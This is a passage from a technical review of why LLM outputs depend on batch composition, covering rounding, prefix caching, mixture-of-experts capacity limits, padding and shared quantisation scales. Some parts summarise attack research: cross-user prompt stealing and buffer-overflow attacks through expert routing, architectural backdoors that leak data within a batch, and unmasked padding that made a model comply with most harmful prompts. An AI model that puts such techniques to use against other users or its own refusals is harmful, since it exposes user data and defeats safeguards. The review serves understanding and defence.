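A rounding difference is very unlikely to change a one-word answer, but it will almost certainly change the text of a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens. Asking such a model for a one-word verdict does not help if it reasons first, because each reasoning token is another chance for the text to change.

Khan and R's experiment allows a rough check of the formula. In batches of four, 104 of the 150 texts (69%) diverged within 128 tokens, and half of those, or 35% of all texts, had diverged by about token 44. If p is constant, the 35% figure implies that 71% would diverge by token 128, close to the observed 69%. Rerunning 60 of the questions one at a time changed none of the texts, so random variation did not cause the divergence.

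The formula treats p as a constant, but it varies with the prompt. In another of Khan and R's conditions, 41% of answers to mathematics problems diverged, compared with 81% of answers to easy multiple-choice questions. Gaps of 0.25 or less were about twice as common for the multiple-choice questions. Using the average p in the formula therefore overstates the divergence of long texts, because answers to prompts with few near ties keep agreeing for longer.

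### Bits, texts and scores

A study of batch dependence can count differing bits, differing texts or differing scores, and the results can be orders of magnitude apart. Khan and R found a gap between bits and texts in speculative decoding, where the server guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them in one pass. This raises the number of tokens per pass even when the batch holds one request. They compared one-token passes with passes of 2 to 32 tokens at 2,459 positions, and the complete set of logits was never bit-identical. In a related test with four guessed tokens per pass, the top token changed at only 0.7% of positions, but this changed 60% of the 128-token texts.

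The GSM8K experiment by Xin and colleagues compares how much load changes the generated texts with how much it changes the scores. It tested Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with 8 requests at a time, 64 at a time, and all 1,319 problems at once.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems whose text changed between loads | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems whose final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
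| Accuracy with 8 requests at a time | 93.71% | 94.69% |
| Accuracy with 64 at a time | 93.93% | 94.92% |
| Accuracy with all at once | 94.01% | 94.62% |

No text changed between loads in SGLang's deterministic mode, which indicates that the changes seen without it came from batching. Most of those changes were harmless, since a solution can use different words and reach the same number. Average accuracy did not detectably change. Each model's highest and lowest figures differ by 0.30 points, or about four problems, and each figure has a statistical uncertainty of about ±1.3 points.

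Accuracy can stay the same while answers change, because some answers flip from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. If a problems become right and b become wrong, there are a + b flips, but the score changes by only a − b problems. When both directions are equally likely, the typical size of a − b is the square root of the number of flips. On a test of 1,319 problems, 33 flips would typically move the score by about six problems, or 0.4 percentage points. On a test of 30 problems, ten flips would typically move it by about three problems, or ten percentage points. A large change in score on a small test therefore does not mean that one batch size makes the model better.

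### What precision changes

This affects how to read the best-known figures on the subject, from Yuan and colleagues. They ran four models with greedy decoding in vLLM under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran every configuration in bfloat16, float16 and float32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models and could generate up to 32,768 tokens, while the other two could generate up to 2,048.

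| Test and number format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, bfloat16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME'24, float16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME'24, float32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, bfloat16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, float16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, float32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

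The paper's headline figure of 9% comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, so one answer changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Both figures are standard deviations, so they measure how much accuracy varied across configurations, not whether any configuration was better.

Response length varied even more. Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the length for each problem and averaged it over the test. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, the average was about 9,200 tokens in bfloat16, 6,000 in float16 and 0 in float32. For the two models that do not reason at length, it was 119 and 211 tokens in bfloat16. An apparent reduction of a few thousand tokens in a model's reasoning could therefore come from a change of configuration, especially if the study used few problems.

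More than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to MATH500 diverged somewhere among the 12 configurations in bfloat16, but only 2.2% did in float32. The divergence formula helps explain why float16 is not enough for long answers. Compared with bfloat16, float16 is 8 times finer and float32 is 65,536 times finer. Suppose p is 0.5% in bfloat16 and shrinks in proportion. A 300-token answer then diverges 78% of the time in bfloat16 and 17% in float16, but a 10,000-token answer diverges 99.8% of the time in float16 and less than 0.1% in float32. The measurements fit this pattern, since float16 cut the variation in answer length by more than half for the two models with short answers but by much less for the reasoning models.

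The 12 configurations differ in hardware as well as batch size, so the table does not isolate the effect of batch size. In a separate comparison, Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the chosen token changed before the outputs diverged. Changing the batch size tended to shift this probability more on four GPUs than on two, particularly in bfloat16.

They also tested random sampling, where evaluators average several answers per problem. On MATH500, accuracy varied more between configurations in bfloat16 than in float32 for all four models, but always by less than half a point. On AIME'24, with 64 answers per problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by 0.37 points in bfloat16 and 0.74 in float32. Since float32 removes nearly all the rounding dependence, this variation probably comes from the random draws. The evidence that rounding affects averaged scores is therefore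 weaker for sampling than for greedy decoding.

### Why a batch of one is not enough

An evaluator might try to avoid these differences by sending one request at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested whether this works when the server uses prefix caching, which most serving engines turn on by default. The server keeps the keys and values from the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later request begins the same way. This saves the most work for agents, which resend the whole conversation at each step of a task. Caching also changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, and therefore the tensor shapes that determine how kernels group their additions.

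The experiment ran 80 multi-step tasks, or episodes, of about ten requests each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of how well models use software tools. Decoding was greedy, the seed was fixed, and the server handled requests one at a time. With prefix caching off, a second run reproduced every token and log-probability in all ten combinations of model, weight format and engine. With caching on, Qwen2.5-7B in the engine llama.cpp took a different course from the uncached run in 36.2% of episodes with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with 4-bit weights. Those runs used one fixed order of episodes, and repeating them with ten random orders gave averages of 37.4% and 82.5%. In vLLM, with 16-bit weights, the figure was 62.5%.

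No randomness was involved, because the cached runs also repeated exactly when the experimenters put the cache into the same state before each run. They still differed from the uncached runs. The batch state B includes the contents of the cache, which depend on earlier requests, so a batch size of one does not fix B or guarantee reproducible results. llama.cpp adds a second cache, also on by default, that stores whole conversations. Repeating the same series of 80 episodes changed 31 of them with this second cache on and only one with it off. That one was the first episode, which started with an empty cache in the first run but not in the second.

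Chaining requests makes a changed answer more likely, as writing longer texts does. On single GSM8K problems with 16-bit weights, caching changed 3.5% of answers. If each of ten chained requests independently had a 3.5% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change would be 1 − 0.965¹⁰, or about 30%. This is not far below the 37.4% observed for episodes, but the workloads are too different for a close comparison.

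The effect of 4-bit weights bears on a disagreement about what causes token flips. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* argues that the risk depends mainly on how often the top two logits are nearly tied, not on the size of the accumulated error. But *Same Request, Different Answer* found that near ties were no more common with 4-bit weights than with 16-bit ones: in both cases, the gap between the top two logits was below 0.1 for about 0.6% of tokens. The error was larger, though. Caching typically changed the gap by 0.16 with 4-bit weights, compared with 0.028 with 16-bit ones. So the frequency of near ties may explain which prompts diverge on a given server, but the size of the error matters when comparing servers whose kernels differ.

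A further test showed that the larger error came mostly from the kernels, not the coarser weights. The experimenters converted the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, which kept their values almost unchanged but made llama.cpp use its 16-bit kernels. Caching then changed 33.4% of episodes, compared with 81.9% for the 4-bit version on the same orders. The kernels for 4-bit weights round the numbers passing through the model to 8 bits, which may magnify small differences, but the study did not test this step separately.

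Average accuracy again did not change detectably. The study compared cached and uncached answers to GSM8K problems in 1,300 pairs and found 20 flips, 13 in favour of the cached answer and 7 against. The net effect was 0.46 points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 1.15. The question remains open for the agent tasks because the models solved only 1.2% to 18.8% of the episodes, too few to compare. The number of flips also depended heavily on the scoring program. The first version accepted only the answer format requested in the prompt and marked 13% to 37% of uncached responses wrong for formatting alone, which inflated the number of flips roughly fourfold.

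## Capacity limits in mixture-of-experts models

A capacity limit can change an answer even when no two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, because with a limit, other users' tokens affect which of the model's weights process a request. The limit is a setting in the code that runs the model, so answers from the same weights can depend on other users' requests on one server but not on another.

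### How a router assigns tokens

In an ordinary ("dense") language model, every token passes through the same block of weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this block with n smaller ones, the experts. A small network called the router reads the token's vector z and gives each expert a gating score. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

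y = g₁(z)e₁(z) + g₂(z)e₂(z) + … + gₙ(z)eₙ(z)

eᵢ(z) is the output of expert i. Its weight gᵢ(z) comes from the gating score and is zero for all but the k chosen experts. For example, Mixtral-8×7B, an open model with n = 8 and k = 2, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024, *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*).

So far, the result for a token depends only on its own text. But routers don't spread tokens evenly. He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, found that the busiest expert in OLMoE, another open model, received more than seven times the average number of tokens. If the experts are on different GPUs, the whole layer has to wait for the busiest one. A capacity limit shortens this wait, and it also avoids wasting memory and computation on very uneven loads. Hayes and colleagues give the usual formula:

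B_e = round(kCBT / n)

The expert capacity B_e is the largest number of tokens that one expert accepts. A batch of B requests with T tokens each contains BT tokens. Each token takes k places across the n experts, so the average load per expert is kBT/n. The slack C is the ratio of capacity to average load, so C = 2 gives each expert room for twice the average.

In the standard method, the layer fills these places in batch order:

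1. The router computes the gating scores of all tokens in the batch.
2. Starting with the first row, the layer assigns each token to its highest-scoring expert, provided that expert still has room.
3. Once it has gone through the whole batch, it starts again with the second-highest scores, and so on up to k.

Suppose two requests of two tokens each share a layer with two experts, k = 1 and C = 1, so that each expert has two places. If expert 1 has the highest score for all four tokens, the first request gets both places in expert 1 and the second gets none. Swapping the two rows reverses the outcome. With k = 2, the first request can also lose places, because the layer places every first choice in the batch before any second choice. A later request's first choices can therefore fill an expert before the first request's second choices are placed.

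Most designs drop a token whose expert is full. The token stays in the text, and a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, carries the token's vector to the next layer without that expert's contribution. If k = 2 and only one of the two experts is full, the other still processes the token. Some designs instead send the token to another expert that has room.

Batch order is a poor basis for choosing which tokens an expert drops. He et al. ran OLMoE on eight benchmarks with different rules for dropping tokens. Its average score was 64.0 without a capacity limit. With C = 1, the average fell to 51.8 when experts were filled in batch order, 53.1 when tokens were dropped at random, and 61.1 when the tokens with the lowest gating scores were dropped. Dropping by gating score also stops a request's row in the batch from affecting which of its tokens are dropped. The model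 is still not batch-invariant, because whether an expert keeps a token depends on how many other tokens in the batch have higher scores for that expert.

### The effect of size alone

The share of tokens that a layer drops depends on the batch size. Suppose a layer has 8 experts, k = 1, C = 1 and at least one place per expert, and each token is equally likely to go to any expert, independently of the others. A token alone in its batch is never dropped. With 8 tokens, each expert has one place, and an expert receives no tokens with probability (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. On average, then, about 34% of the places stay empty, and because there are as many places as tokens, the layer drops the same share of tokens.

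| Tokens in the batch | Places per expert | Expected share of tokens dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 6% |
| 4 | 1 | 17% |
| 8 | 1 | 34% |
| 11 | 1 | 44% |
| 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 16 | 2 | 25% |
| 80 | 10 | 12% |
| 800 | 100 | 4% |

The share falls in large batches because random differences between experts average out. With 800 tokens, an expert receives 100 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 9. For large batches of m tokens, the expected share is approximately

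√((n − 1) / 2πm)

so a batch four times as large drops half the share.

The effect of the batch therefore need not grow steadily with its size, and it doesn't fall steadily either, because rounding the capacity to a whole number causes jumps. In decode, where each request supplies one token, adding a twelfth request would give every expert another place and cut the expected share dropped from 44% to 17%. Someone who tested this layer only with batches of 1 and 800 tokens would see almost no dropping and miss the sizes at which it is common.

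Extra capacity helps most when the load is random. Raising C to 2 reduces the expected share of tokens over capacity from 34% to 8% at 8 tokens, and to practically zero at 800 tokens.

### Skewed traffic

Large batches are safe in this example only because the load is even on average. Suppose instead that half of all tokens go to expert 1 and the rest spread evenly over the other seven. With 800 tokens, about 400 go to expert 1, which has 100 places, so the layer drops about 300 tokens, or 37.5% of the batch. Making the batch larger does not reduce this share. If pⱼ is the long-run share of tokens that go to expert j, the share that a large batch drops approaches

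Σ max(0, pⱼ − C/n), summed over all experts

For 8 tokens, the same skew gives 48%. Even C = 2 would leave 25% in a large batch.

The losses are also uneven between users. In the skewed batch of 800, a token sent to expert 1 has only about a one in four chance of a place, while tokens sent to the other experts almost never lose theirs. The result for a request therefore depends on how similar the other requests in the batch are to it, even if their number stays the same. Hayes and colleagues expect prompts of the same kind, such as arithmetic questions, to have similar expert assignments. If so, an arithmetic question would lose more places among other arithmetic questions than among requests for poems. An attacker could also fill an expert on purpose.

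When a server mixes prefill and decode, a long prompt can keep other requests from using an expert. In the earlier example of a step with 30 requests in decode and 2,000 tokens of a new prompt, the prompt supplies over 98% of the tokens. In the layer described here, each expert would have 254 places. If the prompt came first in the batch and half of its tokens went to expert 1, it would fill that expert, and none of the 30 other requests could use it in that step.

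### When experts pick the tokens

Expert-choice routing reverses the selection. Instead of each token going to its highest-scoring experts, each expert takes the tokens with the highest scores for it, from the whole batch. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, define the number that each expert takes, in the notation used above, as

K = γBT / n

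where γ is the average number of experts per token. Every expert gets exactly K tokens, so the load is perfectly even. Some tokens may go to several experts and others to none.

In this example, there are two experts and four tokens per batch, so γ = 1 gives K = 2. The router gives one token a score of 0.6 for expert 1 and 0.4 for expert 2. The table shows what happens to that token in two different batches.

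| Scores of the other three tokens for expert 1 | Their scores for expert 2 | Expert that processes the token of interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | Expert 1 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | Expert 2 |

Different weights process the token in the two cases, even though the token, its scores and the batch size are the same. A token goes to expert j only if its score is among the K highest for that expert, which depends on the scores of the other tokens in the batch. The model's output for one request is therefore a function of the whole batch.

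With token-choice routing, the usual method, an engine can remove the batch dependence by removing the capacity limit. This doesn't work with expert-choice routing, where each expert selects K tokens. If K equalled the number of tokens in the batch, every expert would process every token, and the model would no longer save the computation that experts are meant to save. Restricting each expert to the tokens of a single request fails during decode, because each request then has only one token for the expert to choose from.

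The number of experts that process a token also depends on batch size. With n = 8, γ = 2 and a single token, the formula gives K = 0.25. If the program rounds this up to 1, all eight experts select the token because there are no others to choose from. In a batch of eight tokens, the average is two experts per token, so a token processed alone would use four times as many.

Yona and colleagues point to a public implementation of expert-choice routing in t5x, a software library. In their experiments, they changed Mixtral's router from token choice to expert choice, so their results don't show that any commercial model routes this way.

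### Which models drop tokens

In August 2023, Sherman Chann suggested in a blog post that GPT-4 gave varying answers at temperature 0 because of competition between tokens, which Puigcerver and colleagues had just described. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's architecture, but it was rumoured to be a mixture of experts. Chann's explanation was plausible, and he was right that other users' requests could cause such variation.

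Thinking Machines Lab later attributed varying answers to varying load. This explanation is more general because it requires only rounding, so it also covers dense models. In the GSM8K experiment by Xin and colleagues, varying load changed many of the texts that Llama-3.1-70B generated, although that model has no experts. Varying answers are therefore not evidence that a model drops tokens. The conjecture about GPT-4 remains untested because outsiders cannot inspect how OpenAI served it.

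The evidence is better for open models, and it mostly shows that they run without a capacity limit. Hayes and colleagues report that Mixtral's default code sets none. To study dropped tokens, they had to add a limit of 38 tokens per expert for a batch of 96 tokens.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model drops no tokens in training or inference. It balances the load across experts instead of capping it. The router adds a bias to each expert's score when it selects experts. After every training step, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. The bias affects which experts a token goes to, but not how much weight their outputs get. For inference, the report mentions separate deployment strategies that keep the load even. He et al. describe one of them, which places copies of the busiest experts on several GPUs. Each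 copy has the same weights, so it can relieve a busy expert without changing the function the model computes. DeepSeek-V3 also restricts each token to experts on a few machines, but it selects these machines by the token's own scores, so the restriction adds no dependence on the batch.

In experiments by Thinking Machines Lab and by Xin and colleagues, batch-invariant kernels were enough to stop the texts generated by Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both mixture-of-experts models, from varying. These kernels don't stop a full expert from dropping tokens, so a capacity limit that dropped many tokens would still have changed some of the texts. This is strong but indirect evidence that no such limit was in effect. The results apply to the engines and loads tested, and another operator could still set a limit.

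He and colleagues say that existing models often run without capacity limits ("dropless") at inference, and their unlimited baselines include versions of OLMoE, Qwen, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral. This is hard to reconcile with Hayes and colleagues' statement a year earlier that many models are trained and deployed with limited places filled in batch order. Neither group surveyed actual deployments. Part of the difference may be that Hayes and colleagues were also describing training, where He and colleagues say Switch Transformer and DeepSeek-V2 dropped tokens. A developer's description of training is therefore not enough to determine whether a model drops tokens when it answers users.

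Even without a capacity limit, experts may increase a model's variation by making it more sensitive to rounding. He et al. found that gating scores decline gradually from one expert to the next, so the lowest-scoring expert selected for a token often scores only slightly above the highest-scoring one left out. A small rounding difference could swap the two. In *BASE*, Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026) found that different experts produce nearly unrelated outputs for the same token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average absolute cosine similarity between these outputs was 0.043, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular vectors to 1 for vectors along the same line. A swap could therefore turn a tiny difference into a much larger one, though the low weights of the experts involved would reduce the effect. Neither paper measured this mechanism, which is an inference from their findings.

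### Faster inference and new limits

Research on faster inference is bringing capacity limits back. He et al. propose adding them to already trained models without retraining. On Mixtral-8×7B-Instruct, a limit of 1.5 times the average load made the model 1.87 times as fast and lowered its average score on nine benchmarks from 74.3 to 73.8. A variant called Expanded Drop lets tokens use spare capacity in other experts on the same GPU. With it, the model was 1.85 times as fast as the original and scored 74.5.

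The speed tests used batches of about 8,000 sequences of 512 tokens each, where random overloads largely average out. A decode step on an ordinary server has far fewer tokens, and the calculation above suggests that the same limit would drop a larger share of them. As in the rounding experiments, flips in opposite directions can also cancel out in the benchmark averages.

Other methods limit the number of different experts that a batch uses, not the number of tokens per expert. This saves time in decode, because the GPU has to read the weights of every expert that at least one token needs. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, calculate how many this is if routing is uniform:

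n(1 − (1 − k/n)ᴮ)

Qwen3 has n = 128 experts and uses k = 8 for each token, so a single request needs 8 experts, but a batch of 16 needs about 82. One method first gives each token only its k₀ highest-scoring experts, with k₀ smaller than k. Each token can then also use experts that the GPU must load for other tokens, up to the usual total of k. At a batch size of 16, this reduced the time spent in expert layers by 39% for Qwen3-30B and 15% for Qwen3-235B, without a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

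Oncescu and colleagues stress that every token is guaranteed a minimum number of experts, whatever the batch. But the additional experts depend on the batch, so the output does too. The layer also rescales the weights of all the experts a token uses to sum to one, so adding an expert changes the influence of the guaranteed ones.

With this method, a request is at a disadvantage when it runs alone, which is usually expected to be the safest case. Oncescu and colleagues note that sharing has no effect in a batch of one, so a single request gets only its k₀ guaranteed experts. Their comparison runs without sharing perform the same computation, so those runs represent a batch of one in the table. GPQA tests models on difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests them on programming. All figures are accuracies in per cent for Qwen3-235B.

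| Benchmark | k₀ = 3, request alone | k₀ = 3, batch of 16 | k₀ = 5, request alone | k₀ = 5, batch of 16 | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 17.5 | 81.4 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | 43.8 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 67.5 | 68.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.7 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 |
| MATH500 | 80.9 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 94.7 |

With k₀ = 3, an evaluator who sent one programming problem at a time would conclude that the model could hardly program, while users of a busy server would get a model close to the original. The accuracy gap is 58 percentage points, whereas rounding differences between batch sizes had no detectable effect on average accuracy in the GSM8K experiment. With the milder setting, k₀ = 5, the gap on LiveCodeBench is still 13 points.

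BASE, the method of Abbasi and colleagues, has the opposite weakness. It loads a fixed number M of experts for the whole batch. To choose them, it predicts how much the layer's output for each token would change without each of the token's experts. It then adds up these predictions over the batch and loads the M experts with the highest totals. If a token's expert isn't loaded, the token uses the next-best one that is. With M = 10, a request to Qwen3-30B-A3B that runs alone gets all 8 of its usual experts, so the model behaves like the original. In a batch of 16, all the requests share 10 experts, and the average score on eight benchmarks was 76.4, compared with 82.5 for the original. A test on single inputs would miss this loss. With M = 16, the loss almost disappeared, and the model was still 60% faster than the original.

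Abbasi and colleagues also varied the batch size from 8 to 128 on three models. They compared BASE with the method of Oncescu and colleagues and with SERE, which replaces missing experts with similar ones. At each batch size, they chose M so that BASE ran about as fast as the faster of the other two. As the batch became smaller, the quality of BASE stayed fairly stable, but the other two methods did worse. In these tests, those two methods guaranteed each token only one expert, so a small batch left few others to share.

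## Padding, shared quantisation scales and batch statistics

Faulty padding, shared quantisation scales and batch statistics can give even a model without experts a functional dependence on the batch.

### Padding and masks

A simple way to run several requests through a model together is to store them in a rectangular array with one row per request. All rows must have the same length, so the program fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. If requests of 20 and 148 tokens share a batch, the shorter one receives 128 padding tokens. Engines with continuous batching can avoid most of this padding by storing the tokens of all requests end to end, but programs that call a model library directly often use the rectangular array.

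The filler must not affect the answer, so a mask m keeps it out when attention turns the score sⱼ of each token j into a weight:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ + mⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢ + mᵢ)

The mask is 0 for real tokens and −∞ for padding. Since exp(−∞) is 0, a padding token has a weight of exactly zero and adds nothing to the softmax denominator.

The position numbers also have to be right. If 128 padding tokens precede a prompt, its first real token sits in column 129 of the array but needs the same position number as when the prompt runs alone. Some models add a different learned vector at each position, so a wrong number changes their input. In many newer models, position affects attention only through the distance between two tokens. Shifting every position by 128 would change nothing in exact arithmetic, but an error that changed the distances would affect the output.

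With a correct mask and correct positions, padding can change the result only through rounding. This can happen even within the same kernel, because padding can change how the kernel groups its additions. Suppose an attention kernel sums its terms in blocks of 32 tokens. A 40-token prompt puts 32 tokens in the first block and 8 in the second. With 10 padding tokens in front, the first block holds 22 real tokens and the second holds 18. The padding contributes only zeros, but the sum may round differently because the real terms are now in different groups.

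Amin, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs*, set out what has to hold for padding to be harmless. They studied language models that fill in many tokens at once over repeated passes, and their system padded all requests in a batch to a common shape. A batch of 16 raised throughput from 0.12 to 1.94 requests per second. They argue that batch size should not affect quality if three conditions hold:

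- padding leaves each request's mask and positions unchanged
- each request samples from its own stream of random numbers
- the batched kernels are numerically equivalent to those for a single request

The second condition matters whenever a server samples at random. If all requests draw random numbers from one stream, an extra request can change which numbers the others receive, and so change their tokens even if every logit stays the same. Cankaya's measurements showed that the third condition often fails with ordinary kernels. Amin and colleagues measured accuracy only for single requests, so their argument about batches remains untested.

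### When the model reads the padding

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, list several ways in which padding can cause errors. Hugging Face's Transformers library treats padding as real text if the caller leaves out the mask. Padding on the right causes trouble when a language model generates text, because the model continues from the end of its row and would write its answer after the padding. It does no harm when a program only scores a text with most language models, because they use only earlier tokens.

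A third fault comes from using the end-of-text token as padding. A program that builds its mask by looking for this token cannot distinguish padding from a real end-of-text token in the prompt, and may mask both. Himelstein and colleagues describe such faults as recurring problems in production, but the evidence they cite for specific faults is mostly forum threads from 2022 and 2023, so it is unclear how common these faults are now.

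One study measured the effect of a missing mask in ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families by putting up to 128 padding tokens in front of a prompt and having the model process them as real tokens. Four or more padding tokens sharply reduced answer quality in both Llama 2 models and Qwen-1.8B, and two other Qwen models also deteriorated badly. The Gemma models kept their quality at every amount of padding and sometimes improved.

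The table shows two of their examples. In the second, the model had to determine whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, but the text did not contain the answer.

| Padding tokens | Llama-2-7B, asked whether it is human | Llama-3.1-8B, asked who was uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Says it is a computer program | The grandfather |
| 1 or 2 | Says it is a computer program | Cannot be determined (correct) |
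| 4 | Says it is an AI | The grandfather |
| 8 | Empty answer | The grandfather |
| 16 | Meaningless text | The grandson |
| 32 or 64 | Meaningless text | The grandfather |
| 128 | Meaningless text | Cannot be determined |

The newer model still wrote fluently, which makes the fault harder to notice, but its answer changed several times. Its refusals changed too. On 200 harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but with 128 it complied with 77.5% of the prompts, according to an automated classifier. Kadadekar found that batch size changed only a few refusals, so rounding has a much smaller effect than padding.

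In a real batch with this fault, a harmful request of 20 tokens would receive 128 padding tokens if another user's request had 148 tokens. An evaluator who ran the same harmful prompts one at a time, or in batches of equally long prompts, would add no padding and see ordinary refusals. Himelstein and colleagues padded the prompts artificially and tested refusals on only one model, so the 77.5% does not estimate how often this happens on real servers.

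Padding can also take up expert capacity, even when the attention mask is correct. The mask applies only to attention, so the router in a mixture-of-experts layer will assign padding tokens to experts unless the code excludes them. Suppose a batch holds seven requests of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. The array has 8,000 positions, of which 6,300 are padding. With 8 experts, k = 1 and C = 1, the capacity formula gives each expert 1,000 places.

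Padding tokens resemble one another, so the router might send all of them to the same expert. If the short requests come first and are padded on the left, the padding in the first two rows is enough to fill that expert, and no real token from the second request onwards could then use it. If the code instead skips padding when it assigns places but still counts it in the capacity formula, each expert has 1,000 places for real tokens instead of about 213, and the layer drops fewer real tokens than it would without the long request.

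### One quantisation scale for the whole batch

Quantisation can make a request's output depend on the other requests in its batch, even without padding. A model's weights are the same for every request, so an engine can choose their scales once. Its activations, the intermediate values it computes from an input, vary with the input, so dynamic quantisation calculates their scale while the model runs. In the per-tensor version, one scale covers a whole array of activations, including those of other requests in the batch.

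Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, identify a widely available operation that does this, DynamicQuantizeLinear, and found over 200 public models in which it connects separate users' inputs. The operation belongs to ONNX, an open format for exchanging models. It finds the smallest and largest values in the entire array and divides the range between them into 255 steps:

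step = (max − min) / 255

stored value = step × round(x / step)

The table shows what happens to two activations of one request, 0.30 and 0.04, when a neighbour's largest activation rises from 1 to 20.

| Range of values in the batch | Step | 0.30 becomes | 0.04 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 0.298 | 0.039 |
| −1 to 20 | 0.0824 | 0.329 | 0 |

With the wider range, the error in the first value grows from about 0.002 to 0.029, and every activation between about −0.041 and 0.041, including the second value, rounds to zero. The next layer uses these altered values, so the difference in the final logits need not be small.

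*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes a more common rule, called absmax, which divides the largest absolute value by 127 to get the step. With this rule, the neighbour would change the stored value of 0.30 from 0.299 to 0.315. One extreme value still reduces the precision of all the others.

A test for this dependence has to vary the contents of the neighbouring requests. If a tester fills the batch with copies of one request, the largest and smallest values are the same at every batch size, so the scale is too, and the test finds no effect from sharing it. Different neighbours could still change the answer, and a larger batch is more likely to include one with an extreme value. If one request in 100 had such a value, a request in a batch of 64 would share its scale with at least one of them about 47% of the time.

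In large language models, however, extreme values are common. Dettmers and colleagues found that some activations were up to 20 times larger than the rest. In models with about 6.7 billion weights, these outliers appeared in every layer and affected about 75% of token positions. Most requests therefore contain outliers that widen the quantisation range, so the shared scale is coarse even when a request runs alone. Another request in the batch widens the range further only if its outliers are larger.

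### Separate scales and fixed scales

An engine can remove this dependence by giving each token its own scale. A neighbour's value of 20 then affects only the neighbour's token. Separate scales can also improve quality. For a model with 13 billion weights, Dettmers and colleagues measured a perplexity (lower means better text prediction) of 19.08 with one absmax scale for the whole array, 16.49 with one scale per row, and 12.45 in float32.

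Combining separate scales with 8-bit integers has the further advantage that the order of additions cannot change the sum of the products. The chip multiplies the integers and adds the products in a 32-bit integer, which is exact as long as the total fits. The largest possible product is 127 × 127, so even a sum of 130,000 products fits. The model's other operations can still depend on rounding. Additions also still round in 8-bit floating-point formats and in engines that convert the integers back to floating point before multiplying, as in the kernels that Cankaya found to be nondeterministic.

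The other solution is to choose the scale in advance, usually from sample inputs. If the fixed range runs from −1 to 1, the engine clips a value of 20 in one request to 1. That unusual request loses accuracy, but the others in the batch keep their precision.

### How LLM.int8() chooses its outliers

LLM.int8() uses a separate scale for each row, but its treatment of outliers can still make requests depend on one another. The activations form a matrix with one row per token and one column per feature. The method multiplies a column in 16-bit precision if it contains any value with a magnitude above 6.0, and in 8-bit otherwise, so an outlier in one request can change the precision used for another. In a model with 13 billion weights, the method brought the perplexity back to 12.45, the same as in float32.

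The rule applies to whole columns. If an engine stacks the tokens of several requests in one matrix, a single value of 6.1 from one user moves that column to 16-bit precision for every request. The method's published diagram shows the outlier columns being separated before the rest is scaled, so removing a column can also change a row's scale. Suppose another user's row contains 5.9 in that column, and its next-largest value is 2.0. When that user's request runs alone, the 5.9 stays in the 8-bit part and sets the scale, and a value of 0.30 elsewhere in the row becomes 0.279. When the request shares a matrix with the 6.1, the column is removed, the 2.0 sets the scale, and the 0.30 becomes 0.299, which is more accurate.

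In prefill, this probably matters little for a large model. Dettmers and colleagues found outliers in at most seven columns in models of up to 13 billion weights, and a long prompt is likely to contain an outlier in each of them on its own. The effect could be larger in decode, where each request contributes one token per step. If a given column had an outlier in 75% of tokens, and tokens were independent, a request run alone would process that column in 8-bit precision at a quarter of its steps. In a batch of eight, at least one token would almost always have an outlier there, so the column would run in 16-bit precision at nearly every step.

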